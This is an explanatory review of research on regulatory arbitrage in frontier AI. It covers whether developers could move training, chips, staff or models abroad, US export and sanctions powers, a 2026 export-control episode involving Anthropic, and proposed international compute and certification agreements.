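# Regulatory Arbitrage and Offshore Frontier AI Development: What AI Governance Researchers Argue

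## What regulatory arbitrage means for AI, and why researchers disagree about the danger

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity across jurisdictions so that lighter rules apply to it. Companies have long done this with tax, banking and shipping. In AI policy, the term mostly comes up in discussions of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. If one country regulates them strictly, they may continue their work in a permissive jurisdiction, a country or special zone with lighter rules on AI development. The strict country would lose jobs and investment but still face any dangers the models pose, since software crosses borders easily.

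Researchers disagree about how likely this is, partly because they use one phrase for several things. Regulatory flight is the form of arbitrage in which the activity itself moves. A company that re-registers in a lightly regulated country and leaves its laboratory where it was has practised arbitrage. If it shuts the laboratory and opens another abroad, that is flight. A frontier developer has at least six things it could move, and it can move most of them without the others:

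- Its headquarters, which can change on paper while everybody keeps the same desk.
- Its training runs, the long computations that produce a model. A developer can run these in a rented data centre abroad and supervise them from home.
- Its chips, the specialised processors that supply compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models.
- Its staff, who need visas and have to want to go.
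- Its trained models, which are files, and which engineers can copy across a border over a network.
- Its product launches. A developer can hold a product back from one country and sell it everywhere else.

Governments can block some of these moves with export controls, which require government permission to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign nationals. A company might be free to re-register overseas but still need a licence to ship its chips there.

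Whether a developer can avoid a strict country's AI law by moving depends on how the law is written. Suppose the law requires an outside safety audit of large AI models. If it is a territorial rule, which applies to activity inside the country, a developer can train its model abroad, skip the audit and still sell the model in that country. A market-access rule prevents this because it applies to anyone who sells into the market, wherever the product was made, so the developer must pass the audit or give up its customers there. But a market-access rule doesn't cover a model that a developer keeps for internal use and sells to nobody in the country.

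### Why governments put up with some arbitrage

Most laws stop at the border, even though market-access rules look like the obvious fix. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), explain why with a simple game between governments and companies. A government starts with a territorial rule because enforcement is cheap where it already has police, inspectors and information. Companies then comply, quit the market or evade. They define evasion as moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the original one. The government can then tolerate the evasion or extend its law to conduct abroad.

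Lancieri and colleagues' main historical precedent for evasion is Google Books. Google scanned books in the United States and successfully defended itself in court there under fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. It also avoided liability in Europe, even though Europeans could use the service, because European copyright law is territorial and the copying had happened elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues liken the scanning to training and the display of snippets to deployment, which makes the case a close analogue for AI. It is a weaker precedent for companies relocating to escape regulation, because Google did the scanning in its home country, served foreign users from there, and did not have to move an existing operation out of Europe.

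Governments sometimes close such gaps. The US Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after a court ruled that the FBI could not make Microsoft hand over emails stored in European data centres. The act requires US-based companies to produce data under a warrant or subpoena, wherever it is stored.

If every country extended its laws in this way, companies would face overlapping and sometimes contradictory duties that they could not escape by moving. They would pay more lawyers, build regional versions of their products and lose economies of scale, and customers would get worse or more expensive products. The article's central trade-off is that governments risk arbitrage if they keep their rules local but add to fragmentation if they extend them. Companies can also shift the outcome in their favour by sharing their gains with a host country. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland,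 which courted technology firms with low taxes and light regulation and left other EU members to bear some of the cost.

Which outcome follows depends on how far countries' preferences diverge and how much scale matters to the business. The article describes four:

1. Multiple local regimes. Countries accept some arbitrage, and companies adapt their products at modest cost, as they do with consumer protection law.
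2. International harmonisation. Governments find fragmentation expensive enough to bridge their differences, as many have partly done in reviewing mergers.
3. Unilateral imposition, or the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU because firms follow them worldwide or other states copy them. Apple put USB-C sockets on its iPhones everywhere after the EU required them.
4. Fragmentation. Each country insists on its own rules whatever the cost, and some companies leave, as Google and Meta left China.

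Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to fragment, with occasional bursts of cooperation inside blocs of friendly countries. Governments now treat a lead in AI as a matter of national security, and the authors doubt that any major power will let another write its rules. They say broad harmonisation would need something like a growing consensus that AI threatens mankind, similar to the consensus that led to safeguards on nuclear weapons.

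Lancieri and colleagues are fairly unworried about companies relocating to escape regulation. They call evasion "relatively rare", even among firms that sell digital goods, partly because companies know that governments can retaliate, but they offer no count to support this. Their account of costs also doesn't settle whether AI developers would move. They argue that evasion costs more for a business tied to large physical assets than for one that sells something intangible, and a frontier developer fits both descriptions because its product is a file that takes a building full of scarce hardware to make. They expected the chip shortage to ease and access to good data to become the tighter constraint. If they are right, the need for hardware will do less over time to keep developers from moving.

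### The industry's warning and the case against it

Companies put the danger more bluntly. In a consultation, the UK government proposed a copyright exception for AI training that would let rights holders opt out. OpenAI objected in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) and asked for a broad exception with no opt-out. Much of its case was that expensive compliance would give developers "incentives to train models elsewhere", that infrastructure money would go to countries with friendlier laws, and that researchers would follow the training work out of Britain.

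The filing contains little evidence of relocation. The consultation asked for quantitative information where possible, but OpenAI gave no figures on this point and named no developer that had left the UK or training run that had moved. Its one concrete example was Stargate, its plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure in the United States, which it said American fair use had helped to make possible. Stargate may indicate where new investment goes, but it is an American company's project at home, not a move out of Britain. OpenAI predicted only a mild consequence for itself, saying the opt-out would make it hard to expand the research team at its UK office, which had opened in 2023 as its first international office. It also listed planning rules and energy prices, alongside copyright, among the factors that decide where developers train.

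The government had also asked about models trained outside the UK. OpenAI replied that copyright is "inherently territorial" and that restricting lawful training in other countries would infringe their sovereignty. So it told ministers that developers could leave, and in its next answer opposed the kind of rule that would remove the advantage of leaving. There are respectable legal reasons for that position, but it is also convenient for a company that trains models abroad and sells them in Britain.

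*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) attacks the reasoning behind such warnings. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. This belief depends on three assumptions: that a temporary gain in speed from deregulation produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that arriving first adds more security than the lack of safeguards takes away.

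Abiri thinks the first assumption fails because AI capabilities spread so fast. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. A country that scraps its rules gains a few months' advantage and keeps the added risk. When its rivals scrap theirs in response, each country also becomes exposed to what the others release, so the race is self-defeating. China also regulates AI more strictly than the argument for racing assumes. It has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and Abiri reports that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months.

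The claim about flight is part of the second assumption, which Abiri addresses mostly by analogy. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme for new products, which cut firms' authorisation time by 40%. Firms that finished the trial attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. California's zero-emission mandate helped create Tesla. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, blames Europe's technology gap mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law and restrictive immigration policy, and much less on digital regulation.

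These examples weaken the idea that regulation always drives business away, but they are only loosely relevant to whether an AI developer would move. Firms that complete a sandbox trial may have been better firms to begin with. California's mandate covers cars sold in the state, so a carmaker could not have escaped it by building its factory elsewhere. An AI developer could avoid a territorial limit on training by moving the training abroad. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules do harm, citing the 2010 American banking reforms, which raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

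The article's closest thing to relocation data comes from the other side of the argument. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British network for start-ups, 43% of UK founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. The survey measured intentions, and it covered headquarters, which are among the easier things to move. Tech Nation linked the departures to shortages of specialist talent and late-stage capital. Abiri also quotes a 2025 warning from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas", but that warning was about a lack of electricity, not safety rules.

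Abiri incorrectly presents OpenAI as warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. In the submission to the White House that Abiri cites, OpenAI (2025) used the phrase to mean that China would benefit because American states can enforce their AI laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. In that scenario, domestic firms are at a disadvantage but none of them relocate, so a government worried about it would need different remedies from one worried about companies leaving.

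So neither side documents a frontier developer that moved its work abroad to escape safety rules, and more recent warnings don't either. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 United Nations University article by Tshilidzi Marwala, suggests that developers who find safety audits too burdensome "might move development" to countries with fewer restrictions, but it gives no example. The actual cases that Lancieri and colleagues report are different. Meta and Apple, for example, held back AI products from Europe, which affected where the products launched but not where they were developed.

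AI developers have not left their home countries so far, but this is weak evidence of what they would do if rules at home became strict. Most leading developers outside China are American, and the United States has lately been permissive. In 2025, President Trump issued an order rescinding earlier AI safety measures. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in a shorter account of their work, describe the order as a possible invitation for companies to shift operations into the country.

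Abiri's argument about diffusion implies that a country gains little by deregulating to stay ahead if rivals catch up within months. But its own strict rules would also provide less safety, because equally capable models would soon appear in places those rules do not cover. The argument makes a decent case for agreements between countries, but a weaker one for regulating alone.

### Small operators are a different problem

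*Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023), a Lawfare article, gives the most pessimistic account of offshore AI and compares AI regulation to the fight against money laundering. Nussbaum imagines a firm that wants to sell election misinformation to a party in a neighbouring country, which is illegal under the firm's home law. A holding company in Bermuda licenses a text-generating model from an Irish firm, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. No single regulator sees the whole arrangement. Shipowners already do something similar with "flags of convenience", registering vessels in Panama or Liberia to avoid safety and labour rules while operating them from elsewhere. Nussbaum argues that software will be even harder to control than ships, which are large and easy to track.

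The article is a prediction from 2023 and reports no actual case. The prediction is plausible for small operators. The firm in the example licenses a model someone else built, and needs only enough computing power to adapt and run it. Its business is illegal at home, so it has little reputation to protect. Nussbaum's proposed remedies suit firms like this. They include making large technology companies help with enforcement, as banks do against money laundering, and setting up cross-border task forces. Nussbaum also expects whistleblowers and journalists to expose the worst abuses, but admits that all this may not work very well.

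Frontier development differs in nearly every respect, and Nussbaum grants the main point, that the most effective systems are "large and expensive" and their owners have much to lose, legally and reputationally. OpenAI described large infrastructure projects as long-term commitments of capital and people. A shell company in Guernsey can receive profits, but frontier development also needs a data centre and engineers to run it.

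The two problems converge over time because the price of any fixed level of capability falls. According to figures Abiri cites, training a model to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, cost $4.6 million that year and $450,000 two years later. An offshore operator can therefore wait for last year's frontier capabilities to become cheap, although developing at the frontier still requires paying the current price, wherever the developer builds.

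## Whether a frontier developer could move its chips, staff and models abroad

Frontier development takes so much hardware that a developer's chips are harder to move than its people or its files. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) based their case for compute governance on this difference in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Compute governance is the use of control over chips, data centres or cloud services to observe or regulate AI development. The nineteen authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. They identify four properties of compute, each of which makes it harder for a developer to move abroad.

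Compute is detectable because of its scale. In 2024 an AI supercomputer had tens of thousands of chips, drew up to dozens of megawatts, and sat in a data centre that could cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars. A developer that moved abroad would need a similar site there, with planning permission and a power supply, and both governments would probably notice. But officials can't tell from the building which models are being trained inside, so they would still depend on the owner to report them. Sastry and colleagues also warn that detection would become harder if developers could spread training across many smaller sites.

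Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. AI developers commonly rent chips from compute providers, usually as a cloud service. They can't take those chips with them if they move abroad, and the provider can cut off their access. Governments have much less control over ideas. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

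Officials can also measure compute by counting chips and looking up how fast each one runs. They could therefore write an export licence that allows a small foreign data centre but not one big enough for a frontier training run.

The remaining property, supply chain concentration, matters most to a developer that leaves its chips behind and tries to buy new ones. In the early 2020s, according to figures Sastry and colleagues collected, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. These figures are dated, but a government with influence over any one of these companies could cut off the chip supply to a developer on another continent. Some proposals for international agreements would use the same leverage to withhold chips from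 countries without AI rules.

Sastry and colleagues also rated staff ("talent") and trained models on the four properties:

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Governments can grant or refuse work visas, but the authors think civil liberties rightly limit how far a state can control where researchers go. A trained model is even easier to move than staff. Running one copy takes far less compute than training did, so regulators would struggle to find the machines it runs on. A developer could therefore move its current model abroad fairly easily and keep using it. But it would need a large data centre to train the next one, and without that it would lose its lead once competitors released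 a better model.

### What Sastry and colleagues say about regulatory flight

They discuss regulatory flight directly in only one paragraph, in Appendix B, which lists research directions. They ask which compute governance measures flight is most likely to undermine and how governments could reduce the chance of it, but they report no finding on either question. The paragraph gives two examples of how flight might happen, and neither involves a frontier developer relocating.

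American export controls on chips encourage other countries to build an advanced chip supply chain without US inputs. China is trying, with limited results so far. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, the share could be around 1% by 2028. A developer that left the American supply chain today would have very few alternative sources of advanced chips.

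Customers may also choose the compute providers least able to monitor them. This is much cheaper than moving a company, because it only requires a contract with a different cloud provider. It probably works better for small operators than for frontier developers, who have few providers to choose from. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

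Sastry and colleagues suggest watching for black-market chips in smaller countries, and chip smuggling has turned out to be extensive. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 provide as much compute as 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. So chips can escape detection in practice, at least when they travel in many small shipments. A developer moving a whole training cluster would have a harder time hiding it.

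### Where the compute is now

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. It traced the chips using customs records and data on domestic production. The American share seems to be growing. It reached 78% of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data.

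That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. A developer that wanted to avoid both American and Chinese jurisdiction would have to find its compute in that share, much of which other customers already use, or wait for somebody to build more.

The US also has more control over AI compute than the location of data centres suggests. The five companies that own most AI compute are all American, and US law applies to them even when they run a data centre in Europe or the Gulf. A developer could escape a rule that covers only training inside the US by moving its training to one of those sites, but the US government could still put pressure on the company running the site.

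### The argument that Washington could block a departure

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines what would happen if an American developer tried to move abroad to escape US government leverage altogether. The company might want to leave because of restrictive safety rules or because the government had become hostile to it. It couldn't keep renting from American cloud providers, since the government could act through them. It would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property.

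The argument starts with AI chips, which fall under the Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses. The president can change what these rules cover without asking Congress. Shipping a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the company still owns it, so the president could stop a developer from sending chips to its own new data centre abroad.

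The next obstacle is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood Research expects this to cover frontier AI slipping out of US control, because presidents have read the clause broadly. If so, the government could stop a company from transferring money or model files even if it moved no chips, and executives who went ahead could go to prison. This obstacle is less certain than the one on chips, because a company that left for an allied country could argue that it posed no foreign threat, and that argument has not been tested in court.

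Redwood Research doubts that a company could get round these powers in secret, partly because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate. A frontier developer would need to move millions of chips, while smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand. Epoch's smuggling estimates support the point about scale, since even the highest is a total for all buyers in China over several years. Banks, shipping companies and cloud providers that helped would also be breaking the law, so the developer would have to do nearly everything itself.

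The company could instead abandon its American assets and start again. The powers described above probably wouldn't stop individual employees from leaving with their own savings. But the company would need new chips, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the main suppliers of data centres to frontier developers, have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States. (Redwood Research found no good estimates of where each developer's compute is, so this step relies on the suppliers' locations.) Washington could threaten chip manufacturers with the loss of American equipment and software if they sold to the company. The company would also lose American investors, and any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have to refuse it as a customer, which would make even paying salaries difficult.

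If a frontier developer moved abroad, its researchers would remember much about how to build models, but Redwood Research thinks they probably wouldn't know enough to keep up with the rivals they had left behind. If they also took the model files, a highly capable system would appear abroad without a long training run to explain it, which would lead investigators to them.

All this assumes that the government would want to act. Redwood Research compares a frontier developer leaving the country to the weapons maker Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. It cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which treated American dominance in AI as a "national security imperative", and the government's purchase of a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. Moving to an allied country might not help, since the United States has pressured allies before, for instance by using sanctions to make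 European companies comply with its Iran policy.

The legal part of the argument is fairly strong for chips, and dependence on American finance may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. The political part is a forecast, because presidents have discretion over these powers, and one who disliked a particular company, or wanted something from the host country, might choose not to use them. Redwood Research concludes that developers can't credibly threaten to relocate in order to resist regulation. If that's right, warnings that regulation will drive companies abroad deserve less weight when they come from American frontier developers, though the argument covers only companies already in the United States.

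### Chip sales, gradual growth and new competitors

The US government might not try very hard to keep a developer at home, however, since it already lets a great deal of AI hardware leave, even to its main rival. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, and a January 2026 rule allowed exports after case-by-case review. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. American companies are also involved in data centres in the Gulf.

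Redwood Research replies that selling chips is different from losing a developer:

- Chip sales benefit American companies such as Nvidia and AMD, whose profits, jobs and taxes stay in the country. The departure of a developer would send some of that abroad for little in return.
- Officials can defend exports as a way to make other countries depend on American technology. They have no similar defence for letting a headquarters go.
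- The government can stop selling chips if AI becomes more strategically important, but it can't easily make a company come back.

This answer is reasonable for a sudden exit, but much weaker for a developer that keeps its American headquarters and puts each new data centre abroad. Nvidia still gets the sale, the host country still comes to depend on American technology, and no single decision looks irreversible, so the reasons for tolerating chip exports apply too. Redwood Research also expects a "substantial backlash" against gradual moves, but its evidence for this is weaker. A Biden administration rule requiring companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States would have limited such moves most directly, but the government has since withdrawn it.

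Not everyone in Washington wants to keep everything at home. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue for building AI infrastructure in allied democracies as well as at home. For now, security risks may slow gradual growth abroad more than American policy does. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI and delay data centres. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* adds that adversaries may increasingly see data centres as targets.

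When founders start a new developer abroad, there is no departing company for the United States to stop. Former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded the French developer Mistral in 2023, and export licensing was unlikely to stop them from changing jobs. The United States could still refuse such a company chips, but it would be acting against an ally's business rather than keeping an American one. A strict American safety law could therefore lead some future founders to start elsewhere, even if every established developer stayed. They would begin with far less compute and money, so their choice to start abroad would probably take years to matter at the frontier.

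### A partial test in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls against a frontier developer, although the company was not trying to leave. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations doing defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, including its own employees. Press accounts differ on who lost access, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

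The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said weaker models could find the same flaws and objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over a narrow problem, but it complied the same day.

The episode supports Redwood Research's view that the executive can act fast and without a new law. It also supports what the essay mostly assumed, that controls would reach models as well as chips. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict foreigners' access to frontier models. The order also locked foreign employees in American offices out of their own company's models. Researchers in that position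 might well consider working in another country.

Since Anthropic did not try to move anything, nobody learned whether the government would block a shipment of chips or freeze a company's money, or whether the courts would allow it. Also, the administration that issued the order was worried about one product's safeguards rather than about keeping a company in the country.

Calls to bring Anthropic to Europe followed in Germany and Austria. Austria made its proposal in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, and released the letter, according to The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026). Austria wanted to keep Europe connected to major AI innovations despite the American restrictions, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026).

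This was nearly the reverse of regulatory flight, since the company would have moved away from a sudden government order and into the EU, which regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. It suggests that developers and their hosts may care about predictability as well as light rules. Anthropic had asked for a transparent process, set out in law, for blocking unsafe models. But moving to Europe would not have solved the immediate problem. While the order lasted, an Austrian engineer could not lawfully have used either model, so hosting them in Vienna would have required the US government's consent.

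The government lifted the controls on 30 June, two days after Reuters reported the Austrian proposal, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. That removed the immediate reason for a move, and Anthropic was still an American company in December 2026. Its ties to Washington had become closer under the settlement, which Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called a "fragile truce". Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models before release, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and a share of compute for its research.

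## International agreements to close the gap between strict and permissive countries

US powers over chips and money can keep an American developer at home only while the president chooses to use them, and they do little about companies founded elsewhere. International agreements would instead give developers less reason to move, either by applying the same rules abroad or by denying chips and customers to those that leave.

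Governments can't negotiate over everything, so Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, compared nine policy areas to see which would benefit most from international rules. They used four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

- Cross-border externalities: one country's AI can harm people in another.
- Regulatory arbitrage: activity can shift to wherever the rules are lightest.
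- Uneven governance capacity: some states lack the staff and expertise to regulate AI alone.
- Interoperability: national systems are more useful if they work together.

Oversight of compute providers was among the areas with strong benefits, along with model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols and content provenance (records of where media came from). The benefits were lower or mixed for chip distribution, which slightly weakens the case for proposals that rely on controlling who gets chips. But those proposals mostly involve withholding chips as a penalty for breaking other rules, which can be useful even if chip distribution alone wouldn't justify a treaty.

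### Common duties for compute providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records of how much compute each customer uses, verify customers' identities and activities, and cut off those who break the rules.

When a customer orders a very large amount of compute, the provider would first verify the customer's identity. It would then use billing and hardware data to estimate how much compute the job had used and whether the customer was training a model or only running one. The provider would report jobs above a set threshold to the government, and it could refuse developers that lacked a required licence. Heim and colleagues think providers already have most of the information they need. But without access to a customer's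 code and data, providers can't see which data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. So a regulator would learn that a large training run was under way but not whether the model was safe.

The checks would affect few customers. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that renting enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, which is more than individuals and university laboratories can afford.

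If every country imposed these duties, a developer that rented a data centre abroad would face the same questions as at home. This is why Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on adoption by many countries. The United States could achieve part of this alone, because five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. But foreign governments may not want American companies reporting on their firms, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that oversight could make it harder for US providers to sell to public bodies abroad. Customers who objected could switch to a provider from a country without the rules.

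A developer with its own data centres could also avoid an outside provider's checks, so Heim and colleagues would treat it as its own customer, with the same duties. That works only where the government is willing to enforce those duties, and a permissive country's government might not be.

### Certifying whole countries

Other proposals put pressure on the permissive government itself. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies. One would build scientific consensus, another would widen access to AI, and a third would conduct safety research. The fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, is the most relevant to arbitrage because it would set international standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Its precedents include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action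 Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Ho and colleagues name getting countries to take part as a key challenge, and a country that attracts business through light rules has a reason to refuse.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose closing this gap with trade restrictions. An International AI Organization would certify countries, and national regulators would deal with individual companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods that had AI from an uncertified country anywhere in their supply chain. They could also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries. A developer that moved to an uncertified country would lose its customers in all certified countries, and so would any manufacturer that built the developer's model into its products.

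Aviation already works roughly like this. ICAO audits each country's safety oversight and publishes the results, but it can't ground planes. If the US Federal Aviation Administration decides that a country falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from flying to the United States. China and the EU have related policies. The FATF checks both a country's laws and whether authorities enforce them. Checking enforcement would matter for AI too, since a permissive country could pass a strict law and ignore it.

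To earn a certificate, a country might have to license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Data centres could not supply unlicensed companies or projects. The 10²⁴ figure was only an example and is now far too low to single out frontier systems. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times as much compute to train. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the threshold as algorithms improved.

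They also suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification. Punishing a rule-breaker usually takes political will, and each country would rather leave it to others. Under this condition, a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate. But if a few large markets left, others might follow, and the agreement could weaken or collapse.

The precedents are encouraging but imperfect. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, although these figures don't measure how much money laundering the recommendations prevented. They also cite shipping, where ports can detain vessels from countries that break international standards. Shipowners still use the flags of convenience that Nussbaum described, though port inspections seem to have limited the practice.

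AI is also harder to inspect at a border. A country can inspect an aircraft when it lands, but a drug or a piece of software may show no trace of the AI model that helped design it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Like any market-access rule, an import ban would miss models kept for internal use.

Military AI falls outside the scheme. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, an August 2026 study, reports that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it covers. The rules that do apply to military systems are often unpublished. A certified government could therefore host a training run under its defence ministry, and other members might have no way to tell which rules, if any, applied.

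### Making chip supply depend on regulation

Sastry and colleagues use the term "negative redistribution" for reducing some countries' or companies' access to compute. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) turns that idea into proposals for two institutions modelled on nuclear controls. One, an International AI Agency, would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. Unlike the body that Trager and colleagues propose, it would monitor companies and computing clusters, and might eventually inspect data centres itself.

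Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would penalize countries that the AI agency had not found compliant. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to these countries until they complied. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that don't accept IAEA safeguards.

Belfield thinks the penalty would work because chips are hard to stockpile. Developers need each new generation to stay competitive, so a country that loses its supply falls behind even if it keeps the chips it has. The agreement would also need few active members, because the companies that matter are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three companies, while each sensitive good on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

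Members would build the system in stages. They would first give every advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies. Random audits would follow. Later chips might have built-in features that confirm their location or stop them working without renewed authorisation. In the last stage, members would withhold chips from countries with no compliant rules.

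Suppose a country with cheap electricity and no frontier AI rules offers to host a training run of 10²⁷ operations. On Sastry and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed and utilisation, the run would occupy about 390,000 Nvidia H100s for 100 days. Newer chips would reduce the number, but it would still be a very large order. If the agreement were fully in force, the host would run into several refusals:

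1. The International AI Agency would find that the host had no compliant rules. It couldn't stop the run, but its finding would oblige members to act.
2. The United States would refuse export licences for Nvidia's chips. This would also stop an American cloud company from shipping its own chips there.
3. Taiwan would block shipments of finished chips from TSMC, and South Korea would hold back memory chips.
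4. The Netherlands and Japan would refuse the equipment the host needed to make its own.
5. Other members would refuse to pass chips on. If some went missing, the registry would identify the last recorded owner, who would have to explain.

The host could still use chips it had bought before the agreement, though these would become outdated. Members might be able to disable newer ones remotely, but Sastry and colleagues call such mechanisms highly speculative. The host could also try to smuggle chips in, but it would need more than half as many as Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China through 2025, and all of them would have to reach one site. That would be very difficult but perhaps not impossible for a determined government.

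Some chip-producing states would weaken the scheme more than others by staying out. If the Netherlands stayed out, the host could order lithography machines but would need years to build a factory to use them. If Taiwan stayed out, TSMC could keep shipping chips, but the United States could threaten to cut off the American equipment and software that TSMC needs. China, which Belfield expects to stay out, could offer Huawei chips, but Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's.

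If the United States stayed out, the scheme would probably fail. Nvidia could sell to the host directly, and American cloud companies could build the data centre. Taiwan could still refuse to ship the chips, but it would be defying the country it relies on for defence. The problem would be worse if the United States also had no compliant rules of its own. The other members would then have to withhold chips from the country with most of the world's AI compute, which is hard to imagine. The agreement could stop a small country from becoming what Belfield calls a "compute haven", but could do little about a permissive superpower.

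### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed an approach that needs less agreement between governments. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they suggest that each government set the outcomes it wants, such as a limit on a particular risk, and license private companies to regulate AI developers to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these companies, and the companies would compete to find better or cheaper methods.

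A private regulator could hold licences in several countries, and governments could recognise its work without adopting one global standard. A developer that moved between those countries would keep the same regulator and gain little from the move. But it could still go to a country that required no private regulator at all, so this approach needs a penalty from one of the other proposals. Private regulators might also compete for customers by being lenient. If governments accepted each other's licences, a regulator could get its licence from the least demanding of them, which would be another form of arbitrage.

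### Objections and replies

Rivalry between the United States and China is a serious obstacle to any global agreement. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the major powers' interests diverge more on AI regulation than on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Each power might also suspect inspectors of stealing its developers' secrets. Trager and colleagues therefore propose leaving inspections to national regulators and, if necessary, starting with a small group of countries. Belfield expects an agency made up of US allies and argues that a Secure Chips Agreement would be less hostile to China than existing export controls, since it would offer China a way to regain access to chips. That offer is now somewhat less valuable because China can already obtain some advanced Nvidia chips under the January 2026 export rule without joining an agreement.

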